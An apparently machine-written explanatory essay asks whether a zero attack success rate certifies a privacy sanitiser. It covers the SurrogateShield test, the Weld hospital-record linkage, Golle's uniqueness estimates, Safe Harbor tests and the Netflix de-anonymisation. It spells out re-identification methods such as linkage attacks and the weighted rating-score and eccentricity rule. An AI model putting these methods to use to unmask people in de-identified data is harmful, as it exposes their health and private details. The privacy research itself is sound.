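# Does a Zero Attack Success Rate Certify a Privacy Sanitiser? The Evidence from Re-identified Data

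## What does an attack success rate of zero report?

A privacy sanitiser is a procedure that removes, masks, replaces or rewrites the personal details in data before anyone else sees it. Official statistical agencies have studied ways of doing this for four decades, according to *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), guidance for US federal agencies from the standards institute NIST. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of text sanitisers, describes how developers now also sanitise text before they train, fine-tune or query a language model with it. Individual users have reasons to sanitise their prompts too. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company receiving a prompt could use its contents to build a dossier on the user, target advertising or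 train stronger models. A privacy guard is a sanitiser that runs inside a language-model system, often with a language model doing part of the work.

The usual way to test a sanitiser is to attack its output and count how often the attack works. Developers often report a count of zero.

### One message, before and after

In this invented example, a sanitiser that detects names and email addresses could turn a chatbot user's message into either of the two lower versions.

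| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I'm Dana Whitfield (dana.whitfield@example.com). I teach the bassoon in a small harbour town and have just started on levetiracetam. Do I have to tell my employer? |
| With placeholders | I'm PERSON (EMAIL). I teach the bassoon in a small harbour town and have just started on levetiracetam. Do I have to tell my employer? |
| With invented values | I'm Carol Brandt (c.brandt@example.net). I teach the bassoon in a small harbour town and have just started on levetiracetam. Do I have to tell my employer? |

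Many tools do this by named entity recognition, in which software labels the stretches of text that name a person, place, organisation and so on, and a rule then replaces them. Microsoft's open-source Presidio is a widely used example. Newer sanitisers have a language model rewrite the text. A remote model can still give a useful answer when it sees placeholders instead of the real details. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how much of her bank balance will remain after rent. The remote model receives only the labels BALANCE and RENT and replies that RENT should be subtracted from BALANCE. The user's own device then does the subtraction with the real figures.

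Dana's name and email address are direct identifiers, meaning that each is enough to identify her on its own. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) also count phone numbers, social security numbers and bank accounts as direct identifiers. Their *Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* consists of 1,268 court cases with the personal information marked up.

The bassoon and the harbour town are still there in all three versions, and probably few people both teach the bassoon and live by a harbour. Details like these are quasi-identifiers. None of them identifies a person alone, but a few together can, as Latanya Sweeney found for the ZIP code, birth date and sex of most Americans. Names and account numbers come in a manageable number of types, but Pilán and colleagues treat the types of quasi-identifier as unbounded. Their examples include nationality, employer, places visited and number of criminal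 convictions. A sanitiser with a fixed list of things to remove will therefore always leave some quasi-identifiers in.

To identify the bassoon teacher as Dana, an attacker needs auxiliary information, which is anything known from outside the sanitised data. Here the staff page of a music school on the coast might be enough. In the Netflix study, the best-known case, it was public film ratings. Garfinkel and colleagues describe a hospital that deletes names and patient numbers from a file of test results but keeps the room and time of each visit. Anyone who has a second file with rooms, times and names can join the two and match every test to a name. This is called a linkage attack. The hospital cannot know whether such a second file exists, so the NIST guidance recommends against calling data "anonymised" at all.

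Re-identification means connecting a text without direct identifiers to the person it describes, as when the attacker finds the staff page and concludes that Dana wrote the message. Attribute inference means working out a private fact about a person, and it does not require re-identification. Levetiracetam is a drug for epilepsy, so anybody who reads the message can guess the writer's illness without knowing who the writer is. Pilán and colleagues give an example from court cases. Suppose that every case in a dataset involving people of one nationality ended in the same verdict. Then someone who knows that a neighbour of that nationality is in the dataset also knows the neighbour's verdict, without working out which case is the neighbour's.

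### Successes over attempts

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the number of attempts that succeeded divided by the number of attempts. If $z_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, then over $n$ attempts

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i .$$

An ASR is easy to calculate, but deciding what goes into it is difficult. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. Doctors use a trial to learn about patients who were not in it, and two trials are comparable only if they estimate the same thing. Two-year survival on a new drug, for example, should not be compared with three-year survival on an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues show that researchers make similar mistakes when comparing ASRs for jailbreaking, the practice of getting a chatbot to comply with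 requests it ought to refuse. They recommend first writing down the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a sanitiser, this involves four choices: the attacker, the attacker's knowledge, the records tested and the success event, meaning what the tester counts as a successful attack.

Changing only the attacker can change the attack success rate substantially. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, ran Presidio over 53 interview transcripts and then had language-model agents with web search try to identify the interviewees. The agents identified between 26 and 40 of them, depending on which of three models did the searching. When the transcripts had gone through versions of Li and colleagues' own sanitiser instead, the same agents identified between 0 and 7. The study therefore also includes a zero, alongside results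 above zero for closely related set-ups.

The attacker's knowledge is separate from the attacker's skill. Those agents started with a transcript and the open web. In *A False Sense of Privacy* by Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), the attacker already has reworded versions of three facts from a person's original record and uses them to find that person's record in the sanitised dataset. An acquaintance might know roughly that much, whereas a test that gives the attacker no prior facts about the person measures the danger from strangers.

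The success rate also depends on the subject and difficulty of the records tested. Pham and colleagues tried to link anonymous prompts to the users who wrote them by comparing the prompts with each user's earlier conversations. In SWE-Chat, a collection of exchanges with coding assistants, the attack correctly linked at least one conversation for roughly 50 to 75% of users. In WildChat, a collection of general chatbot conversations, it did so for at most 10%. Both figures allow the attack to accept 10% of outsiders by mistake. Krčo and colleagues put the risk of re-identification after sanitising at 44% when the text gave personal details in their standard form and at 69% when it gave them in unusual forms. Li and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, taking 53 transcripts from a set of 1,250 because an earlier attack had already identified the people in them. Their result of 26 to 40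 out of 53 is therefore a fair test of Presidio on exposed people, but a poor guide to interviews in general.

Testers perhaps differ most in what they count as a successful attack. Yuan and colleagues protect the exact wording of values that a user has declared sensitive and measure only leaks of that wording, so by design they do not count whatever a label such as RENT gives away. In *LCGuard* (2026), a defence for AI agents that exchange information, a second language model judges whether the attacker's reconstruction means the same as the original, so a paraphrase counts. Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified if the attacker infers one direct identifier, or enough quasi-identifiers that fewer than five people in the United States are likely to share them. Pham and colleagues count an attack as successful if it links a prompt to its author, even if it recovers no hidden words.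 The same sanitised text could therefore score zero under one definition and much higher under another.

### A zero from June 2026

The running example is SurrogateShield, which its developers published in June 2026. The program runs on the user's device and intercepts each message on its way to a language-model provider. It replaces the personal values it detects with invented ones of the same type, then puts the real values back when the reply arrives. In the developers' example, Sarah Chen of Tempe, Arizona, asks for a letter to her landlord, Mr Thompson. The provider receives a request from Ashley Wise of Springfield, with a different social security number and street address, but Mr Thompson's name is unchanged.

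Detection works in three stages. First, pattern rules catch values with a regular format, such as email addresses and social security numbers, and for credit card numbers the program also verifies the checksum. A named entity recogniser from the spaCy software library then labels people, places and organisations. Finally, DistilBERT, a small language model, rechecks cases where the recogniser has low confidence. The stages cover 22 types of personal information, and the program also warns the user about ten combinations of quasi-identifiers, such as a ZIP code with a date of birth. A random generator produces the invented values, which pass the same format checks as real ones. An encrypted file on the device links each invented value to the real one it replaces.

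The developers first tested the detector on 1,124 queries about made-up people, written by the language model Claude Sonnet, with an answer key listing every personal value. The detector scored 98.87% on F1, which combines the share of its finds that were right with the share of listed values that it found. No listed value appeared intact in any outgoing message. This can happen even with an F1 score below 100%, because the scoring counts a find with the wrong boundaries as a miss, although replacing part of a value still breaks it up.

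That zero involved no attacker, but the attack success rate of zero came from a further test that did. The test used 100 queries containing 196 personal values in total. The attacker was Claude Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Sonnet, prompted to recover the original information from the sanitised message. Haiku was told that the message had been sanitised and which types of value had been replaced. An attempt succeeded if Haiku's answer contained the exact original value, ignoring capitalisation.

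Haiku recovered 0 of the 196 values. When the developers ran the same attack on the same values after Presidio had replaced them with placeholders, Haiku recovered 3 (1.53%), comprising one of 53 personal names and two of 17 place names. They argue that a placeholder shows the attacker where something is missing and what type of thing it was, so the attacker can guess it from the surrounding words, while an invented name looks like any other name. They chose Haiku over a larger model to save money, after a pilot on 20 queries in which neither Haiku nor Sonnet recovered anything.

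### Measurement and certificate

The result of 0 out of 196 is a measurement. One attacker with a certain amount of knowledge tried certain records, and by a stated definition of success it failed every time. A certificate is a justified statement that attack success stays below a limit for every attacker in a defined class. In symbols, with $A$ for an attacker, $\mathcal{C}$ for the class and $\delta$ for the limit, a certificate has the form

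$$\Pr[A \text{ succeeds}] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } A \in \mathcal{C}.$$

A certificate has to cover every attacker in a class, which might be all programs that see only the sanitised message, or all people with a search engine and a week to spare. Nobody can test them all, so the certificate has to rest on an argument about how the sanitiser works. The best-known arguments of this kind use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output.

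One successful attack proves that an attack is possible, but a failed attack does not rule out success by someone with another method or one more fact about the person. Xin and colleagues say of their own test that a bad privacy score reveals a failure, whereas a good one "does not certify safety against all possible attacks".

SurrogateShield also makes an argument in the style of a certificate. It argues that no model of any size can recover the real value from the invented one, because the invented value is random and has no statistical relationship to the real one. It allows an exception for messages in which the remaining words almost determine the missing value. The argument covers a very wide class of attackers, but it defines success narrowly, as recovering a value that the program has replaced.

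Someone deciding whether to send Dana's question through a sanitiser has to consider attackers who have not tried yet and what they may already know. What, if anything, can we infer about those attackers from a count of zero successes?

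## How did ZIP code, birth date and sex identify people in medical data?

A future attacker may hold a second file that the owner of the data never considered, as happened in Massachusetts in 1997. The state's Group Insurance Commission had released hospital data on state employees to researchers studying the quality and cost of care. The data covered about 135,000 patients, and the commission had removed their names and addresses. According to the legal scholar Paul Ohm, quoted in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012), Weld assured the public that this protected patients' privacy. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, looked for Weld's record in the data.

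### The governor's hospital record

Weld lived in Cambridge, and Sweeney bought the city's voter registration list for twenty dollars (Sweeney, 2000, *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*). The list gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. The hospital data had no names, but each record also included ZIP code, birth date and sex, along with diagnoses, procedures and medications.

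To link them, an attacker looks up Weld in the voter list, notes his ZIP code, birth date and sex, and checks whether any other voter has the same three values. In Ohm's account, Weld was one of six people in Cambridge with his birth date. Three of the six were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. A hospital record with the same three values should therefore be his, and the attacker can read his diagnoses and prescriptions. Sweeney sent Weld's records to the governor's office.

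ZIP code, birth date and sex are ordinary fields, but together they allow many combinations. Sweeney counted 365 birthdays over 100 years, two sexes and five ZIP codes on the Cambridge list, which makes 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. Most combinations match no voter, and most voters are the only person with their combination.

### Why three ordinary fields are enough

Suppose that a ZIP code has $n$ residents and that there are $M$ equally likely combinations of birth date and sex. Any one neighbour misses your combination with probability $1 - 1/M$. You are alone if all $n-1$ neighbours miss it, so

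$$\Pr[\text{alone}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{n-1} \approx e^{-n/M}.$$

With 365 birthdays, two sexes and 75 possible years of birth, there are $M = 365 \times 2 \times 75 = 54{,}750$ possible combinations of birth date and sex. The formula gives each resident of a ZIP code of 10,000 people an 83% chance of being the only person there with their combination. In a ZIP code of 25,000 people, the chance is 63%.

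The formula assumes that every combination is equally likely, which isn't true in real towns. People in large age groups and crowded ZIP codes are more likely to share their combination with someone else, as American Scientist (2014) noted about a similar calculation. Weld's ZIP code, 02138, is near Harvard and MIT and full of students. Barth-Jones counts about a thousand 20-year-old men there and, from the 2000 census, 174 men aged 50. Within one sex and one year of age, only the birthday varies, so $M$ is 365. The formula then gives a 20-year-old man about a 6% chance of being the only one with his birth date, and a 50-year-old man like Weld about 62%.

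Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of the US population, 216 million of 248 million people, probably had a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

Her method was cruder than these figures suggest. For each ZIP code, she had the number of residents in eight age groups, and she calculated how many combinations of birth date and sex were possible in each group. For ages 19 to 24, there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380. If a group had no more people than combinations, she counted everybody in it as probably unique. Otherwise she counted nobody. The ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24, slightly over the limit, so she counted none of them.

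Sweeney's rule errs in both directions. In a group of exactly 4,380 people, it counts everyone as unique, but by the formula above only about 37% would be. In a group just over the limit, it counts no one as unique, although about a third still would be. Since 87% of Americans lived in groups under the limit, the overcount is probably much larger than the undercount.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, redid the estimate with finer data. The 2000 census gives the number of males and females of each single year of age in each of 33,233 ZIP code areas. Golle assumed that births fall evenly over the year and calculated how many people in each of these small groups would have a birthday to themselves. If a group has $n$ people, the expected number is

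$$f_1(n) = n\left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{n-1},$$

which is the same reasoning as before with $M = 365$. The assumption of evenness now covers only the days within a year, where it is close to true, and no longer covers ages or ZIP codes. The table gives the share of the US population that Golle found to be unique by sex, place and three degrees of detail about birth.

| Known about birth | With 5-digit ZIP code | With county |
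|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

For 1990, the year of Sweeney's data, Golle got 61%. He could not explain why Sweeney got 87%, because he lacked details of her method, but he suspected the coarse age groups in the 1990 tables. The all-or-nothing rule seems likely to explain much of the gap. The lower figure is the better estimate, and it still means that most Americans had a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex, which many organisations collect.

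The table also shows that identification depends heavily on the day and month of birth. Without them, $M$ falls from 54,750 to 150, and by the simple formula practically nobody in a ZIP code of 10,000 would be unique. Golle's figure of 0.2% is higher, presumably because some ZIP codes are tiny and very old people have few contemporaries. A few people can therefore be very exposed even when the average risk across a population is low.

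People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. At county level, 14.8% of people were unique on sex and full birth date, but 43.6% were in a group of five or fewer. An attacker who knows one more fact about someone in such a group, such as the month of an operation, may be able to pick out that person's record.

### From a unique combination to a name

An attacker has to rely on the files available, and so can fail to re-identify even a person whose combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex is unique in the population. Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, centres his criticism of the Weld story on this point.

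Cambridge had about 99,000 residents at the time, so the voter list covered only about 55% of them. Anyone missing from the list was safe from an attack that used it. The gaps in the list also made the other matches less certain. Weld was the only voter in ZIP code 02138 with his birth date and sex, but an unregistered man in the same ZIP code could have had the same birth date, and the hospital record could have been that man's.

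Barth-Jones estimates that the voter list alone gave a 62 to 66% chance of a correct match, based on the 150 to 175 men of Weld's age in the ZIP code. This looks too low because those men include registered voters, and according to the list, no other registered man there had Weld's birthday. Only an unregistered man could have shared it. Barth-Jones puts the unregistered share of the city's adults at about 35%, which would be about 61 of 174 men. The same formula then gives an 85% chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday. Even if one did, the match would be wrong only if the record belonged to him. The criticism still holds in principle, though, because an attacker with only the two files could not have been sure.

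Weld's fame made the match certain. On 18 May 1996 he collapsed on stage while receiving an honorary degree at Bentley College. Newspapers reported that an ambulance took him to Deaconess Waltham Hospital, that doctors gave him a stress test and other examinations, and that he went home the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone could compare a hospital record with those reports, and Barth-Jones concludes that the voter list was unnecessary.

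He is right that the case does not prove that anyone can be identified with a twenty-dollar voter list. But the attacker could have used newspapers instead, which would not have reassured the commission. News reports are auxiliary information too, and these matched the record more closely than the voter list did. They also cover people much less famous than a governor. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney searched the health data that Washington State sold or shared for records matching newspaper stories about hospital visits. She found the record in 35 of 81 cases, or 43%. Washington then tightened its rules on what the data could contain.

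Barth-Jones estimates the risk from an attacker who has only a voter list and does not know the people on it. Of about 88,000 adults in Cambridge, around 45,000 probably had a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex, and about 29,000 of them were registered to vote. Only those who were also state employees with a hospital stay in the right period could be in the insurance data, and an attacker would not normally know who they were.

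Errors in the data reduce the yield further. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, explain why an attacker needs to verify a match that looks perfect. Several people may fit the record, a clerk may have mistyped a birth date or swapped two digits of a ZIP code, or the attacker's second file may come from a different year, when the person lived elsewhere.

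Sweeney later tested the three fields on profiles from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their genetic and medical information. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that 579 of the 1,130 volunteers she reviewed had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, Sweeney and her team named 241 of the 579, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct, counting nicknames as matches.

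Barth-Jones objected to the 42% in a post included in Meyer's *Press and Reporting Considerations for Recent Re-Identification Demonstration Attacks*. The attack had named about 80 of the volunteers only because their names were in the titles of files they uploaded. Without them, the count falls to about 161, or 28%. In *Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy*, testimony to a federal advisory committee, Barth-Jones (2016) presented 28%, 63% and 87% as competing answers to how many people the three fields identify. But the 63% is an estimate of how many people are unique on those fields, while the 28% is the share of volunteers one team managed to name with the records it had. A team with better records could name more volunteers even if the share of people who are unique stayed the same.

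### What the record of attacks looks like

The Weld case influenced the privacy rule that the US government issued under HIPAA, the 1996 law on health insurance and medical records. One way to comply, known as Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of detail. The year of birth can stay, as can the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Barth-Jones calculates that after these changes Weld would have shared his year of birth, sex and area with 7,299 others. Sweeney estimated that only 0.04% of Americans are unique on the three fields in this coarser form.

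By 2011 some lawyers and computer scientists were arguing that removing identifiers had failed altogether. El Emam and colleagues searched the literature for actual re-identifications of people, leaving out studies that only estimated the risk. They found 14 attacks, 11 of which were reported in enough detail to calculate a success rate. The average rate was 26% across those 11 and 34% for health data alone.

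Neither average is very useful as a forecast. The 95% confidence intervals are about 5% to 48% for all attacks and 0% to 74% for attacks on health data. The attacks also had little in common. In one, an expert witness identified 18 of 20 people from a cancer registry. The review counted the Weld attack as 1 success among 135,000 records, although Sweeney was looking for one man and found him. The averages therefore mix rates per record with rates per target, which can differ enormously for the same attack.

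Publication may also bias the average in either direction. El Emam and colleagues suggest that researchers and editors find failed attacks uninteresting, while malicious attackers have reason to hide their successes. They calculated that 23 unpublished studies with a 10% success rate would be enough to lower the average significantly, and they considered that many plausible.

Only 2 of the 14 attacks in the review were on data that the owner had de-identified to an existing standard. One was on a sample of UK census records, which researchers matched to a household survey. They found 219 unique matches and confirmed 8 matches, but the reviewers could not work out what proportion of the records was at risk. The other was a test of hospital records that met Safe Harbor. The remaining 12 attacks show that removing names, or doing little more than that, often fails, but they don't show how well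 the stricter standards work.

In *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) added to the review's disclosures that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics, which gave him a commercial interest in the subject. This is a reason to be careful with the review's framing, but readers can check its table of attacks, and Sweeney accepted in later work that the evidence on Safe Harbor data was thin. The evidence on hospital records has not grown much since. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text data for health research?* (2025) still relies on the same review and the same single test of standard-compliant health data.

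### Two patients out of fifteen thousand

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, a federal health agency, commissioned that test, and Kwok and Lafky reported it in 2011. According to Barth-Jones, a team of statisticians received records of about 15,000 hospital admissions of Hispanic patients in one hospital system between 2004 and 2009. The records already met the Safe Harbor standard. The team acted as an intruder who buys a commercial database, which is more complete than a voter list. The hospital system checked the team's matches against the real names.

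The commercial file had 30,000 records, according to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*. The team found 20 suspected matches. Two were correct, which is 0.013% of the 15,000 records. Under the most cautious assumptions about what an intruder might know, the team put the risk below 0.22%, or about 33 records.

This is strong evidence about the attack it tested, because the sample was large, the attacker had a good second file, and someone who knew the true identities checked the matches. A real intruder would have been worse off than the 0.013% suggests, because 18 of the 20 names were wrong and the intruder could not have told from the files which 2 were right.

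But Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues point out in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* that the attack used only demographic fields. Safe Harbor makes birth dates and ZIP codes coarser to prevent matching on them, so the test confirmed that the rule works as intended. The test did not use the diagnoses and procedures that remain in the records, or consider an attacker who already knows about a particular hospital stay. Sweeney made this objection in an interview for Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*. Deven McGraw, a health department official responsible for the rule, answered that it was never meant to eliminate the risk. She added that people kept citing attacks on poorly protected data as evidence against data that met the standard.

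Both have a point, and later experiments help to distinguish their claims. *Risks to Patient Privacy* repeated the newspaper attack on hospital data from Maine and Vermont. It reports that 3.2% of matches in Maine and 10.6% in Vermont would still succeed after Safe Harbor redaction. These rates apply to people whose hospital visits made the news, so they don't indicate the risk to the average patient. They are still hundreds of times higher than 0.013% because of what the attacker knew beforehand.

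Sweeney and colleagues also attacked non-hospital data from an earlier study, which had measured pollutants in 50 Californian homes and recorded details of the houses and residents. The researchers split into two teams. One kept the names and addresses, and the other tried to recover them from a redacted version of the data.

The attacking team first had to work out which neighbourhood each record came from, because the data contained no ZIP codes. Published results from the pollution study gave the range of outdoor fluoranthene, an air pollutant, in each community. The team used the fluoranthene measurements in the records as a quasi-identifier. It compared them with the published ranges, checked the answer against published demographics, and correctly assigned all 50 records to either the town of Bolinas or the city of Richmond.

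To identify participants in Atchison Village, a Richmond neighbourhood of 450 homes, the team bought the county's property tax file for $35 and matched the records to addresses by floor area and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. It then took the names of people who had lived at those addresses from a data broker's website and compared them with each participant's sex, ethnicity, age and move-in date. The team correctly named 8 of the 32 participants there (25%) when the data gave exact years of birth, as Safe Harbor allows, but only 1 when the data gave birth years in ranges of 10 or 20 years.

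The 25% rate does not apply to hospital records. The attackers knew that each participant lived in one of 450 homes, whereas Safe Harbor allows a three-digit ZIP code only if its area has more than 20,000 people. Hospital records also do not list bedrooms. They do list diagnoses and procedures, which nobody in the Kwok and Lafky test tried to match on.

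## How were Netflix subscribers identified from their film ratings?

In October 2006, Netflix published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had given to 17,770 films between December 1999 and December 2005. Netflix, then a DVD rental company, was offering a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. Each entry consisted of a subscriber number, a film, a score from one to five stars and the date of the rating. The data contained no birth dates, ZIP codes or diagnoses.

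Netflix said in the FAQ on the contest's website that the data contained no customer information that should be kept private. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) reproduces its reasons. Netflix said it had removed everything that identified customers, published less than a tenth of its data, and altered some of what it published. It wrote that even people who knew all their own ratings and dates "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data".

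Two weeks after the release, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of the University of Texas at Austin published a first draft showing how to find a subscriber's record from a handful of ratings.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also checked how much Netflix had altered the data. They asked some acquaintances for their rating histories from Netflix's website and found two of them in the release. One person's record differed from the history in 1 of 306 ratings and the other's in 5 of 229, and the subscribers may have made some of those changes later. They could not tell how many dates Netflix had changed or how many ratings it had deleted. Heavier alteration would have hidden people better, but it would also have damaged the patterns contestants needed to find. For at least these two people, knowing all their ratings was enough to identify them, contrary to what Netflix had said.

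### Finding one record among 480,189

Most attackers would know far less than a full rating history. An attacker might know a few films a colleague has watched, roughly how much she liked them and roughly when she rated them, and some of this information may be wrong.

The attacker first compares each known rating with the same film in every published record. The similarity, Sim, is 1 if the stars and dates are close enough and 0 if they are not, or if the record lacks the film. The attacker decides what counts as close, for example within one star and 14 days. The attacker then adds up the similarities for each record, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. Half the office may have seen the latest blockbuster, so a match on an obscure documentary is much better evidence. The score of a candidate record $r'$ is

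$$\text{Score}(r') = \sum_{i} w_i \,\text{Sim}(a_i, r'_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log n_i},$$

where the sum runs over the films the attacker knows about, $a_i$ is what the attacker believes about film $i$, $r'_i$ is the candidate's entry for it, and $n_i$ is the number of subscribers who rated it.

Some record will always have the highest score, even if the colleague is not in the data at all. So the attacker accepts the best record only if it is far enough ahead of the second best. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two highest scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores, the rule is to accept when

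$$\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sigma} \ge \phi .$$

Narayanan and Shmatikov call this ratio the eccentricity and set the threshold $\phi$ at 1.5.

This invented example has four known films and three candidate records. A film matches if the rating in the record is within one star of the known rating and its date is within 14 days of the known date. All logarithms are natural.

| Film (subscribers who rated it) | Weight | Attacker's belief | Record A | Record B | Record C |
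|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster (150,000) | 0.084 | 4 stars, 3 March | 5 stars, 9 March | 1 star, 5 March | 4 stars, 1 March |
| Comedy (20,000) | 0.101 | 5 stars, 10 March | 4 stars, 20 March | 5 stars, 12 March | none |
| Documentary (400) | 0.167 | 2 stars, 15 March | none | 2 stars, 15 March | none |
| Silent film (50) | 0.256 | 5 stars, 2 April | none | 4 stars, 9 April | none |
| **Score** | | | **0.185** | **0.524** | **0.084** |

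Record B scores highest even though the attacker was wrong about the blockbuster. The three scores have a standard deviation of 0.188, so the eccentricity is (0.524 − 0.185) / 0.188 = 1.80, and the attacker accepts record B. If the attacker had not known about the silent film, B would still have come first, with 0.268 against 0.185 for A. But the eccentricity would have been only 1.10, so the attacker would have had to conclude there was no match.

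The eccentricity cannot exceed 2.12 with three records, but it can reach several hundred with half a million, because nearly all the records then score close to zero, which makes the standard deviation tiny.

For the Netflix data, Narayanan and Shmatikov replaced the all-or-nothing similarity in the score with a graded one, so that a rating two days off counts for more than one 20 days off. They scaled rating gaps by 1.5 stars and date gaps by 30 days, choosing these values because they gave the best results. The printed formula lacks the minus and absolute value signs it needs, so taken literally it would reward some large gaps.

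The acceptance rule also matters for Netflix's point that it published only a sample. The release covered about an eighth of Netflix's subscribers at the end of 2005, so most people an attacker might look for were not in it. To test whether the algorithm could tell when a record was missing, Narayanan and Shmatikov gave it a few ratings from a random record and ran it on the data, then deleted that record and ran it again. With enough known ratings, it usually found the record the first time and reported no match the second time.

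### Simulated attackers and real people

The paper's best-known results come from simulation. Narayanan and Shmatikov picked subscribers from the release, took a few ratings from each one's record, made the dates less precise and tested whether the algorithm could find the record again. With eight ratings, of which two could be completely wrong, and dates up to 14 days off, the algorithm identified 99% of records. With two ratings and dates up to three days off, it identified 68%.

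The attack also came close to identifying the other 32%. Picking one record out of 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, where each bit halves the list of candidates. After two ratings, the attacker needed only about 3 more bits, equivalent to choosing from about eight records. Another fact, such as when the person joined Netflix, might then be enough to identify their record.

Someone who has heard a colleague talk about films probably doesn't know which day she rated them. Without dates, two ratings were no longer enough, but the algorithm still identified 84% of subscribers when the attacker knew the exact star ratings for six out of eight films outside the 500 most rated. 90% of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

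All these percentages apply only if the target is in the release and the attacker already has the ratings. Like Golle's 63%, they measure how distinctive the records are, not how many people a real attacker could have named.

Narayanan and Shmatikov tried the attack on real people using the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post film ratings publicly, often under their own names. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they collected ratings from only a few dozen users. The algorithm matched two of them to Netflix records, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15. One match relied mainly on the star ratings and the other mainly on the dates. The eccentricity was at most 2 for nearly all the other users.

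Nobody confirmed the two matches, since only Netflix knew whose records they were. But a gap of 28 or even 15 standard deviations is hard to explain by chance when the gaps for other users from the same website were at most 2. Two matches among a few dozen IMDb users can't be used to estimate the attack's success rate, because nobody knows how many of those users had Netflix accounts, and even if they all did, only about one in eight would have been in the release. Narayanan and Shmatikov present the result as a proof of concept. Schneier (2007), in *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't*, likewise stressed that they had not reversed the anonymity of the whole dataset.

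On Netflix, one of the two people had rated films about politics and religion, and films with gay themes, that did not appear on his public IMDb page. Narayanan and Shmatikov inferred his opinions from the scores. Some of these inferences were little better than guesses, but an employer or relative might have made the same ones. He had chosen which ratings to make public on IMDb, and the Netflix release exposed the others even if the inferences were wrong.

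### The lawsuit and the second contest

Netflix at first rejected the findings as "absolutely without merit", according to Narayanan and Shmatikov's *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010). In August 2009 the company announced a second contest, whose data would have included customers' ages, sex and ZIP codes, fields similar to those Sweeney had used to find Governor Weld.

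Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, contacted Netflix that October with concerns about re-identification. In December, subscribers sued over the first release. According to the law firm Proskauer's account of the complaint, *Netflix sued for largest voluntary privacy breach to date* (2009), the subscribers alleged that Netflix had violated the Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 law on the disclosure of video rental records, and cited the research as evidence that the data was not anonymous.

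Netflix settled the suit and dropped the second contest in March 2010 (The New York Times, *Netflix Cancels Contest Plans and Settles Suit*, 2010). The FTC closed its investigation the same day. In the closing letter, Mithal (2010), an associate director at the agency, notes that Netflix had assured it that any future dataset would go only to researchers who agreed by contract to limits on its use. Mithal leaves open whether Netflix had broken the law, and because of the settlement no court decided the question.

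### Why film ratings are hard to anonymise

Making fields coarser, as Safe Harbor does, works fairly well for demographic data because there are few fields and many people share each coarse value. The Netflix data, by contrast, had a column for each of 17,770 films. The average subscriber had rated 209 of them, so the data was sparse, meaning that most of the table (about 99%) was empty.

In sparse data, hardly anyone's record closely resembles another person's. Narayanan and Shmatikov measured the overlap between two subscribers as the number of films both had rated divided by the number either had rated. Even ignoring star ratings and dates, they found that most subscribers had no overlap above one half with any other record in the release.

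Their proof that this makes people identifiable is short. Suppose that every wrong record agrees with the target's record on at most a share $q$ of the target's ratings. If the attacker knows $m$ ratings picked at random from the target's record, a given wrong record matches all of them with a probability of at most about $q^m$. Among $N$ records, the expected number of wrong ones that match everything is therefore at most about

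$$N q^m .$$

If wrong records could agree with the target on half the ratings, eight known ratings might leave as many as 1,900 false matches among Netflix's 480,189 records. If they agree on no more than a tenth, the expected number of false matches is 0.005, and a record that matches all eight is almost certainly the right one.

To prevent re-identification, a publisher has to make records resemble one another, which means deleting or blurring most of their contents. Removing the rare films would not be enough, because less popular titles together make up a large part of what people watch. Removing the star ratings would not be enough either, because the set of films alone is distinctive. The contest also depended on the same differences between subscribers that made them identifiable.

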